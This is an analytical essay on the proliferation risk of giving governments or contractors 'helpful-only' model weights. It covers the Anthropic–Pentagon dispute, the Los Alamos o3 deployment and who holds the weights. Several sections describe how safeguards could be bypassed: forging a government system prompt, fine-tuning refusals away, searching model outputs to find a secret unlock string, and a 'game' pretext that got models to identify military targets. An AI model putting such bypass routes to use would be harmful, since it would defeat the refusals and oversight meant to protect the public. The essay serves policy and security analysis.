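# Proliferation Risk from Helpful-Only Model Weights Held by Governments and Contractors

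## Model weights, safety training and helpful-only models

A helpful-only model is an AI model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. AI companies make such versions of their own models, mostly for testing. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have work that ordinary commercial models refuse to do, and a company could serve them by handing over a helpful-only version. This raises a worry about proliferation, the arms-control term for the spread of dangerous weapons to new holders. A model is a file that someone can steal, leak or copy, and nobody can recall the copies. If a company instead lets an agency use an ordinary model more freely, it can later withdraw that permission.

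Frontier models, the most capable of their time, already run on government hardware. No public source confirms that any government holds a helpful-only version of such a model, so the argument is about what would follow if a government did.

### How training sets the weights

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A language model takes in text and uses these numbers to compute a probability for every fragment that could come next. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that made it.

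Developers set these numbers in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they start from random values, run an enormous body of text through the model, and adjust the weights little by little so that the model assigns a higher probability to the fragment that came next. In symbols, with θ for the weights, pretraining lowers −log p<sub>θ</sub>(next fragment | text so far), added up over the whole body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

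Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes both stages in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document that reports how the developer tested the model before release. According to the card, Anthropic first pretrained the model on web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then post-trained it to behave as an assistant with the values that Anthropic has written down for it.

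Safety training is the part of this process that makes a model decline certain requests. Methods vary, and coverage grows by subject. According to OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, these models can reason about the company's safety policies when they answer a potentially unsafe prompt. OpenAI began safety training specific to cybersecurity only with GPT-5.2, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Whatever the method, safety training further adjusts the model's weights, the same numbers that store its knowledge of French and chemistry. The tendency to refuse is stored there too, so the file contains no list of forbidden topics that someone could find and delete. A change that training makes and the weights store is called a weight-level change.

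### Why developers make helpful-only versions

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model that exists during training and "does not include any safeguards". Its card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes helpful-only snapshots (copies of a model saved during training) as models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". "Removed" could mean either that Anthropic trained the refusals away or that it left them out of that copy's training. The difference matters little for theft, because either way the file contains a capable model that does what its user asks.

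Developers make helpful-only models mainly to measure what a model can do. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone acquire a virus learns very little from a refusal. Anthropic therefore ran its automated chemical and biological tests of Opus 5 on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. In a test of influence operations, the finished Opus 5 refused the tasks, so testing it alone would not have shown whether the model could run an operation on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to do so.

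Safeguards can also hide progress from one model to the next. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests, and that with safeguards the two performed about the same. (Testing without safeguards need not mean testing a helpful-only model. It can also mean switching off the software around an ordinary one.)

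Developers also use these models to generate training data. A classifier, a separate model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, needs many examples of forbidden exchanges, and a model that refuses harmful requests is poorly suited to writing them. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers for Opus 5 on a dataset of exchanges that broke its rules, then on attacks that its automated testers generated. It does not name the models that wrote this material, though a helpful-only model would be the obvious choice.

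Anthropic, at least, therefore has helpful-only weights regardless of what governments request. A government order would change the number of copies and who looks after them.

### Three places where a restriction can sit

Safety training puts restrictions in a model's weights. A developer can also put restrictions in the context, which is the text the model is given to respond to. It contains the user's request, usually preceded by a system prompt with instructions from whoever runs the service. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than with no system prompt. Instructions can also loosen restrictions. A context permission is one that someone gives to an unchanged model through its instructions or account settings, and can edit or withdraw in the same way.

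External safeguards are the classifiers, monitoring and account checks that run around a model and are not part of its weights. Anthropic screens for cyber misuse of Opus 5 in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe checks all traffic by examining the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A classifier then decides whether to block the conversations that the probe flags. Although the probe uses the model's activations, it is separate software, and someone who runs the weights on another machine does not need to install it.

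Developers combine safety training, which changes a model's weights, with safeguards outside the weights. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had trained its model Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. It had also strengthened safeguards outside the weights, with extra protections against misuse and monitoring that can stop suspicious activity.

A model's answer y depends on its weights θ, the instructions c in its context and the user's request x, so it can be written as y = f(θ, c, x). A filter g then determines whether y reaches the user. The developer of a hosted model controls θ, c and g. A thief with a copy of θ can choose c and leave out g.

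### One request, followed through all three

Suppose an analyst in a military cyber unit asks a commercial model to reverse-engineer a compiled piece of captured malware and explain how it spreads. The request is legitimate, but it looks much like one a malware author might make about a rival's malware.

External safeguards may block a request before the model responds. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a remedy for defenders the company has vetted, who face fewer classifier blocks on work such as malware analysis and reverse engineering compiled programs. The safeguards still block credential theft and malware deployment. Anthropic offers similar exemptions through its Cyber Verification Program. Such an exemption is a context permission, because the company grants it through the account and doesn't need to change the weights.

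The next layer is the context. If the system prompt tells the model to avoid security topics, the model politely refuses the analyst's request. Whoever runs the service can replace that instruction with one saying that the user is an authorised analyst. How much this helps depends on how far the model's safety training lets instructions change its behaviour. Outsiders cannot always easily tell which layer caused a refusal. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a working exploit of a published vulnerability. Default GPT-5.5 either triggers a flag or declines in its own words, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit. Fewer classifier blocks would explain why the request is no longer flagged, but not why the model no longer declines, so vetting presumably also changes something else, perhaps the instructions that the model receives.

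Developers can also make a model more permissive by changing its weights. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused a request to try an exploit against a live server, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carried it out. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive on security tasks. Fine-tuning (a short round of further training) made its predecessor, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refuse less readily and added skill at examining compiled software for malware. Both models have altered weights, but neither is helpful-only, because the permissiveness OpenAI describes applies to security work and not, say, to nerve agents.

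| Loosening | Restriction it removes | What still restrains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from classifiers for a vetted account | External safeguards, for the approved activity | Safety training, instructions, the remaining classifiers |
| New instructions in the system prompt | Restrictions in the context | Safety training, external safeguards |
| Further training on one subject, as with GPT-5.4-Cyber | Refusals in the weights on that subject | Refusals on other subjects, instructions, external safeguards |
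| Helpful-only training | Refusals in the weights on all subjects | Instructions and external safeguards, if the holder uses any |

*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) includes figures that suggest how much the weights and the external safeguards each contribute to refusals. On a set of requests about advanced cybersecurity work, such as bypassing authentication, the standard model GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. If OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by further training, as it did the earlier Cyber models, then nearly all the refusals on these requests come from the weights. Someone who stole Sol's weights without the external safeguards would still have a model that, at first, refused almost all such requests. The requests lean towards attack, though, and the split may well be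 different for plain malware analysis.

### What a helpful-only model is not

News coverage of military AI uses "unrestricted" to mean several different things. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The term does not indicate what the model refuses to do, and an open-weight model may have had thorough safety training. Helpful-only models are not necessarily open-weight and may be kept at a single site.

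A jailbroken model is an ordinary model that a user has got to comply with a request it would normally refuse, by changing the wording of the request and not the weights. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reported that researchers at the testing company Vals AI found that about half of the commercial models they tried would identify military targets immediately, and almost all would do so when told it was for a game.

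Government variants are commercial models that a developer has adapted for government users. In June 2025, Anthropic announced a set for US national security agencies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as its other models. The change makes sense because a cleared analyst has little use for a model that refuses to work with classified documents, but it covers only that kind of material. Anthropic does not say whether it reduced refusals through training, settings or both.

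Usage terms bind the customer, not the model, so a model under looser terms may go on refusing exactly as before. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in Albergotti's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (2026), called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, described in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allows all lawful purposes, subject to some stated limits. But OpenAI says that it is not providing "guardrails off" or non-safety-trained models, and that it runs the classifiers itself.

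Some phrases do not show which layer they concern. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the clause came from a draft and is not in the final contract. OpenAI could have met the clause as written with exemptions, fine-tuning on military subjects or a helpful-only model. Only the last of these would have created helpful-only weights.

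### The argument in five premises

The case against making helpful-only models for governments rests on five claims.

1. A weight-level change travels with every copy of the weights.
2. Government use puts copies outside the developer's custody, meaning its physical and administrative control.
3. Those copies can leak, through outside theft or through insiders and contractors.
4. A thief gains more from a helpful-only copy than from an ordinary one.
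5. What the thief gains is not already freely available.

They are meant to support the conclusion that supplying a government with a helpful-only model creates a lasting proliferation risk that a context permission on an ordinary model would not, and that this risk counts against supplying one.

Let p be the chance that a government's copy of a model leaks. Let H be the harm that a thief could do with a helpful-only copy, and H₀ the harm with an ordinary copy, both measured beyond what freely available models already allow. Putting a helpful-only model on government machines instead of an ordinary one raises the expected harm by p(H − H₀). If the alternative is a context permission on a model that stays on the developer's servers, the government would hold no copy, so the increase is pH. Premises 2 and 3 are about p, and they apply to any weights in government hands, helpful-only or not.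 Premise 4 is that H is larger than H₀, and premise 5 is that H is more than zero.

A developer could in principle keep a helpful-only model on its own servers and let a government agency use it from there, much as OpenAI says it serves the Pentagon only through the cloud. The agency could then use the model without holding its weights, so Premise 2 does not follow from government use alone.

A sceptic is most likely to challenge premises 4 and 5. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee's informal list of an attacker's motives, provides material for both objections. A thief with an ordinary model could fine-tune away its safety measures to make a helpful-only model, which would shrink the gap between H and H₀ to the cost of that fine-tuning. Banerjee also reasons that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, stolen frontier weights have little marginal value.

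## What can be withdrawn: a permission compared with a copied model

Premise 1, that a weight-level change travels with every copy of the weights, is hard to dispute. The change consists of different numbers in a file, and anyone who copies the file copies the numbers. But the argument also assumes that, by contrast, whoever gives a context permission can take it back. Whether they can depends on where the model runs.

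Revoking a permission here means stopping a particular holder from using it, whether or not that holder cooperates. A claim that a permission is revocable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who can withdraw it, from whom, and how fast. For example, a developer can cancel a customer's licence in an afternoon, ending the customer's right to use the model. But if the weights are on the customer's own machines, the model will still run just as well.

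Someone can block a user's requests x only if they control at least one of the weights θ, the instructions c, the filter g, or the machine that runs them.

### An authorised user on the developer's cloud

A vetted analyst who uses a commercial model over the internet has only permission to use it. The developer can delete a line from the system prompt, switch a classifier back on or close the account, and the change applies from the next request. The developer may also notice misuse. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

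Events in early 2026 roughly show how quickly this kind of access can end, although in this case the customers ended it. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies, announced the immediate suspension of all Anthropic models on its AI platform. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, the Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks, and by the end of the following week the Treasury's systems no longer offered the models. Most of these steps involved only cutting a connection or removing the models from a list of options.

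Developers can also relax a model's restrictions for one customer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. She does not say what they changed. If it was an exemption or an instruction, Anthropic could later undo it for that agency alone.

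Withdrawing permission stops only future answers. If the model writes an exploit for an analyst on Monday and the developer closes the account on Tuesday, the analyst still has the exploit.

### An authorised user on an air-gapped network

On an air-gapped network, the analyst still controls only x, but the developer controls nothing, because the weights, the instructions and any filter are on machines that the government or its contractors run. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about whether a developer in that position really is powerless.

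Anthropic had supplied Claude under terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic refused, and in early March he designated it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of sensitive defense systems.

The government's case began with the fear that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, which Under Secretary Emil Michael described in a memo of 2 March. On 17 March he told the court that this was reasonably likely, partly on the evidence that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised doubts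 about whether the company would make its software stop working. Any supplier who can turn off a planning tool has some say over when an army can use it.

Anthropic answered that it had no such power. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, declared in March that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'", according to the WIRED story *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*. He wrote that its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a model, or read what military users typed. They could deliver an update only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington much the same on 22 April, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

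Judge Lin treated the following account as undisputed. Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and after that it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, runs with a monitoring tool that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The two prohibitions at the centre of the dispute were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

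Ramasamy's account calls for some caution because he works for the company whose case depended on these facts. But the government had a motive to rebut him and access to the machines, and it did not. In his next declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the shutdown claim and discussed only the risk in updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". In March they had told the court that the Pentagon was working with cloud providers to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not make unilateral changes, so officials may not have been certain at first how the system was set up.

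It is less clear whether these systems are strictly air-gapped. The order refers to national security systems, but *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Ramasamy's testimony that Claude operates inside an air-gapped system. The distinction hardly matters for revocation, which depends on whether the developer can access the systems, and on the unrebutted evidence Anthropic cannot.

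### Two rulings on the same label

Press reports from August to October 2026 appear to disagree about who won because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and different courts reviewed the two designations and reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law aimed at sabotage by an adversary. She found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 by two votes to one. That designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

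The D.C. majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates, and did not find that Anthropic has a kill switch. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Bot Mutiny quotes the judges' reply to the kill-switch point, that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The judges also held that the 2018 act covers manipulation that denies a product's function, whatever the supplier's motive.

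Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" required subversive and deceptive acts, which would leave out a contractor that openly enforces its terms. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a risk. That is hard to square with the passages Bot Mutiny quotes, or with her having dissented at all.)

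The case is still pending. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because the circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

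### Who can withdraw a permission on a classified network

Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to reach a copy the Pentagon already has. Anthropic's remaining influence comes from its control over the next version, which is a weak means of revocation. A developer could train a stricter model, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and they could keep the old one. The developer could also stop supplying new versions, but the customer would still have an ageing model that works.

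The developer cannot revoke a context permission on an air-gapped network either. Suppose the system prompt on a classified network tells an ordinary model that its users are cleared analysts and that it should help them take malware apart. That prompt is text on a government machine, so the developer cannot edit it, just as it could not delete a helpful-only model's weights from that machine.

The government operator can still withdraw a permission. An administrator can remove the sentence that grants it for one office, or close one analyst's account, in minutes. Giving up a whole model takes longer because, although deleting the file is quick, people who have built their work around the model need a replacement. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, while several civilian agencies had cut off access within days. Hegseth had said that Anthropic would continue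 to provide its services for up to six months to allow a seamless transition to another supplier.

Withdrawing a permission is enough to make an ordinary model refuse again. A helpful-only model has no refusals to return to, so the operator has to add and maintain every restriction, for example by closing accounts or putting a classifier around the model.

Safety training is also the only developer restriction that reliably goes with the model onto a classified network. The contract has no technical force there, and the developer's monitoring and classifiers stay behind. Premise 1 applies to refusals as much as to their absence, since both are copied with the weights. A government that dislikes a supplier's influence therefore has a reason to want the refusals removed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the D.C. majority counted earlier refusals by Claude in the government's favour,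 even though Anthropic had since resolved them.

The dispute complicates the hope that developers will keep control of a model by keeping the ability to turn it off. The easier it is for a developer to withdraw permission, the more the arrangement resembles the one the Pentagon said it feared. On the D.C. majority's reading of the statute, a company that hosts a model and can turn it off would seem to pose a clearer risk than Anthropic did. That ability alone may not be enough to establish a risk, because the court also gave weight to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The Pentagon has also accepted cloud-only terms from OpenAI, so its objection to depending on a supplier's servers is evidently negotiable.

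### A thief with a copy

A thief who has the weights and enough computing power controls θ, c and x, and decides whether there is a g. NTIA's *Public Safety*, from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, considers a similar situation, in which the weights are openly published. It concludes that nobody can feasibly reverse such a release. It also finds that the methods a hosted service uses against misuse, such as moderating the data users send to the model, do not reliably work on models whose weights are widely available.

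A stolen model may spread less widely than a published one. An intelligence service that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, and police who catch a lone insider might recover the only copy. But they could not be sure that no others existed, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

### Telling a stolen model that it works for the government

If a model becomes permissive when its instructions state that it is serving a government, anyone who steals the weights can write those instructions. This could undermine the safety advantage that a context permission appears to have over a copied model, even where the developer hosts the model.

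The objection works because a context permission consists of a sentence in the system prompt, which its author can delete, and the model's tendency to act on that sentence. Training puts this tendency in the weights, and every copy includes it, as premise 1 states.

Suppose a developer trains its commercial model to drop its refusals whenever the system prompt contains a statement c\*, such as that the user works for a defence agency. On its own servers, the developer inserts c\* only for accounts it has checked. The security comes from that check and from the developer's control of the system prompt, not from the wording of c\*. A thief can type c\* on another machine and get the answers the agency would get, because f(θ, c\*, x) depends on the text and not on who typed it. If c\* unlocks everything, the thief has in effect stolen a helpful-only model, and H₀, the harm from an ordinary copy,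 has risen to H.

A model that turns permissive when told to could even leave the developer worse off than a separate helpful-only model, which might stay in one secure location. If the switchable model is the same file that the developer serves to all its customers, every copy in commercial data centres would contain the looser behaviour, and jailbreakers could look for it without stealing the weights.

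What a false claim can unlock in present models seems to vary by subject. The pretext of a game worked on almost all the models in the Vals AI tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all advanced cybersecurity requests even without its system-level guardrails. Those requests may not have included a forged government prompt, so a determined forger might do better. The damage from a forged prompt depends on what the developer has trained the model to do when it sees a real one. If a real government prompt only gets the model to discuss classified documents, a forged one would do no more than that.

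### When a secret credential would help

A developer could try to make c\* impossible to guess by training the model to loosen its restrictions only when the context contains a long random string k. If k has 128 random bits, it has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, far too many for a thief to try one at a time.

This helps only if k does not leak along with the weights. On a government network, the string k would be in the system prompt, quite possibly on the same machines as the weights, so a thief who took one would probably take both. This protection could help more against theft from the developer or a commercial data centre, because nobody needs to keep k there.

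Even then, a neural network is a poor way to enforce a password. A well-designed password check doesn't reveal how close a wrong guess was, but a model's output probabilities change gradually with its input. A thief with the weights can compute those changes and use them to search for a string that works, or works well enough. It is hard to say how difficult that search would be in a frontier model. If k leaked, the developer could not replace it in copies that others already held, because those copies learned k in training.

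The thief can also ignore k and fine-tune the refusals away. Let C be the cost of turning an ordinary stolen copy into a permissive one. The thief will take the cheaper route, so

C = min(C<sub>context</sub>, C<sub>training</sub>),

where C<sub>context</sub> is the cost of finding text that unlocks the model and C<sub>training</sub> is the cost of removing its refusals by further training. When a plain sentence unlocks the model, C<sub>context</sub> is close to zero. A secret credential raises it, but raising it above C<sub>training</sub> achieves nothing more. For a helpful-only copy C is zero from the start. So a credential can restore some of the difference between the two kinds of stolen model, up to whatever it costs to retrain one. (Encrypting the weights or tying them to particular hardware works differently, because it aims to stop the thief from running the model at all.)

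### How much of the contrast is left

A permission keeps some advantages even if someone can forge the prompt that grants it. If an agency uses an ordinary model on the developer's servers, nobody has to make or send out a second, less restricted model file. The developer may still keep a helpful-only version for testing, but fewer copies exist, in fewer places. If the agency insists on an air-gapped network, a new copy has to go there whether the model is ordinary or helpful-only, and the advantage of sending an ordinary one shrinks to C.

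| Who has the model | Context permission on an ordinary model | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised user on the developer's cloud | The developer can withdraw it from the next request, and the model refuses again | The developer can close the account just as fast, but has a looser file to guard |
| Authorised user on an air-gapped network | The government operator can withdraw it in minutes; the developer cannot | The operator can close accounts or add filters; the developer can do neither |
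| Thief with a copy | Nobody can withdraw it; the thief has to find the right context or retrain the model | Nobody can withdraw it, and the model complies at once |

The other advantage appears when someone steals a login instead of the weights. If a thief makes r harmful requests a day through a vetted analyst's account and the provider closes it after T days, the thief gets rT answers. A thief with the weights file can continue for the whole window of advantage, the W days during which the model can do things that no freely available model can. At the same daily rate, the file gives W/T times as many answers. If the provider closed the account after three days and the window lasted six months, the file would give about sixty times as many. These figures are illustrative, and a thief with little hardware might get answers more slowly from the file than through the account.

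The advantage of revocable access also depends on monitoring, because an account that nobody monitors can stay open for as long as a stolen copy of the model would be useful. The developer can monitor accounts on its own cloud, but on a classified network the government has to do it. For Claude Gov, government staff or contractors have to read risk scores that Anthropic never sees.

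## Who holds the weights in government deployments

Premise 2, that government use puts copies of the weights outside the developer's custody, is true of only some deployments, and press releases often don't make clear which kind they describe. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data*, a legal guide for companies that sell AI to the military, advises them to find out early whether their product will run in an agency's or prime contractor's environment, in one the customer controls, or on their own servers. The guide is mainly about data and legal duties, but where the product runs also determines who could copy the model.

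Copying a model requires access to the storage that holds its weights or to the machines that load them. Analysts who only use a chat window have neither, so the people who could copy it are administrators, engineers and couriers.

| Arrangement | Who has custody | Who could copy the file |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The developer, often on rented machines | Some of the developer's staff, and staff of the data centres it rents |
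| Developer-run cloud for classified work | The developer, perhaps sharing physical control with a cloud company | Cleared staff of both companies |
| Third-party cloud or contractor enclave | The cloud company or contractor | Its administrators, and any subcontractor that maintains the machines |
| Government-owned hardware | The agency, or the contractor that runs the site | Administrators on site, and whoever delivers the file |
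| Devices in the field | The unit that carries the device | Anyone who gets hold of the device and defeats its protection |

### How the arrangements differ in practice

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's machines and get answers back, so it can serve a whole army without creating a new holder of the weights. The number of users is a poor guide to the number of holders under other arrangements too. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, serves more than three million employees, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who complained that the platform has no API access and that they could not build agents on it.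 Such users have no more access to the weights than a member of the public with a ChatGPT account.

A developer that runs a cloud for classified work controls the software but may not control the building, because AI developers rent much of their computing and classified networks need specially approved data centres. If another company owns the racks, its technicians may be able to reach the disks that hold the weights. The developer then depends on encryption, and on that company's vetting of its staff, to prevent someone from copying the weights.

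When a model runs in a third-party cloud or a contractor enclave (a closed-off computing area that a contractor runs), someone other than the developer holds the weights from the start. The Decoder reported in early 2026 that Claude was available on classified networks through third-party providers. The developer doesn't need to have a contract with the government. TechRadar reported that the Pentagon had earlier used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, under different policies from OpenAI's, because Microsoft had a licence to the technology.

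These enclaves can involve several companies. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan by CoreWeave, a cloud company, and Leidos, a defense contractor, to run CoreWeave's AI systems inside data centres accredited for highly classified intelligence. A developer whose weights went there would probably have to trust the staff of both companies.

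A customer may still hold a model's weights after it stops using the model. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". If copies of Claude's weights remain on a contractor's disks or in a backup, they can still leak until someone deletes them all. Anthropic told the courts that it has no access to these systems, so it could not check the deletion itself.

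Devices in the field are the hardest to guard because an enemy can capture them. FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure*, which reads somewhat like a vendor's pitch, describes agencies that put models close to where they collect data so the systems keep working when a connection fails. This is weak evidence about frontier models, which generally need more computing power than a drone or a soldier's laptop has. Smaller models are more likely to be used in the field, and a thief would gain less from stealing them.

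### Los Alamos and Venado

The clearest public case of frontier weights on government hardware is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025, as part of a partnership with the US national laboratories, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another o-series reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories, would share Venado. Los Alamos announced that it would move the machine to a classified network.

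OpenAI delivered the weights of o3, then one of the most capable models in the world, to the laboratory by hand in May 2025. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating published in April 2026 after visiting the laboratory that January, reports that OpenAI's representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security.

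Delivering the weights by courier was sensible because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, and a courier avoids sending the file across a network where someone might intercept it. But the use of briefcases also shows how portable a model is. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. The delivery drives also hold copies of the weights, and Vox does not report what happened to those drives after the installation.

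Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, for work that included studying how plutonium ages. Its director, Thom Mason, called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computing resource like Venado. The statement confirms the installation but does not describe how the model was delivered, so the details about briefcases and guards rest on Vox's account. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons laboratories, published almost the same text as *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), but with "o-series" in place of "o3".

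The accounts also differ slightly on dates. Vox reports that scientists first used the model for a wide range of research, and that Venado moved to the secure network in August. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the move as under way on 15 May, and the laboratory's August statement placed it "earlier this year". Perhaps the move took all summer, or Vox gave the date of the announcement. If Vox is right, o3's weights spent about three months on a machine that was not yet on the classified network, though it was still cut off from the internet.

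Triad National Security, a private company, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, so the Venado administrators who could copy o3's weights probably work for Triad rather than the government. OpenAI's January 2025 announcement promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from researchers with security clearances. These measures may influence how scientists use the model, but they do not stop an administrator from copying the weights.

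The three laboratories sharing the machine can all use a single copy of the weights, since scientists, according to Vox, access the model from their desktop computers much as they would any chatbot. The laboratory planned to open two more supercomputers in the summer of 2026, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less classified science. If both ran OpenAI's models locally, each would need its own copy of the weights.

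The laboratory calls the model on Venado OpenAI's latest o3 reasoning model, and Vox calls it the company's flagship. Neither describes it as helpful-only. Research on explosives and plutonium could easily trigger refusals, and OpenAI might have adjusted the model for that reason, but neither account mentions such a change. The Los Alamos deployment therefore supports premise 2 for ordinary frontier weights, but it doesn't show whether any developer would hand over a helpful-only model in the same way.

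### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

OpenAI took a different approach with the Pentagon. Under their February 2026 agreement, the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models only through the cloud. OpenAI says that because it runs and updates the classifiers itself, it can check that the Pentagon respects the agreed limits. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the models.

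OpenAI also refuses to put its models on edge devices (machines in the field) because, it says, such devices might be used in autonomous weapons. The refusal also keeps the weights off hardware that an enemy could capture.

If OpenAI describes the arrangement accurately, premise 2 is false or nearly false for this deployment, because the Pentagon uses the models while OpenAI keeps custody of the weights, perhaps together with whichever company owns the data centre. But these terms cover only one contract. OpenAI had already let its weights go to Los Alamos, so it does not require cloud-only deployment for every government customer.

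OpenAI defended the deal partly by claiming that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no company and gave no evidence, and it was justifying a contract just after a rival's talks with the same customer had collapsed. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that any developer supplied helpful-only weights. The missing guardrails might be classifiers that the developer could no longer run on a classified network, or the change might be a narrow reduction in refusals like the one Anthropic describes for Claude Gov.

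### What the Pentagon asked for

Reuters reported in early 2026, according to The Decoder, that the Pentagon wanted companies to offer their models on classified networks without the usual restrictions on use. Under Secretary Emil Michael told executives at a White House meeting that the military wanted models at every classification level. The request as reported did not require a helpful-only model, because a company could drop its usage terms and deliver the same weights.

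The contract document lists the testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told Biddle that "minimal refusal rates" probably refers to "little or no safeguards on the model being used".

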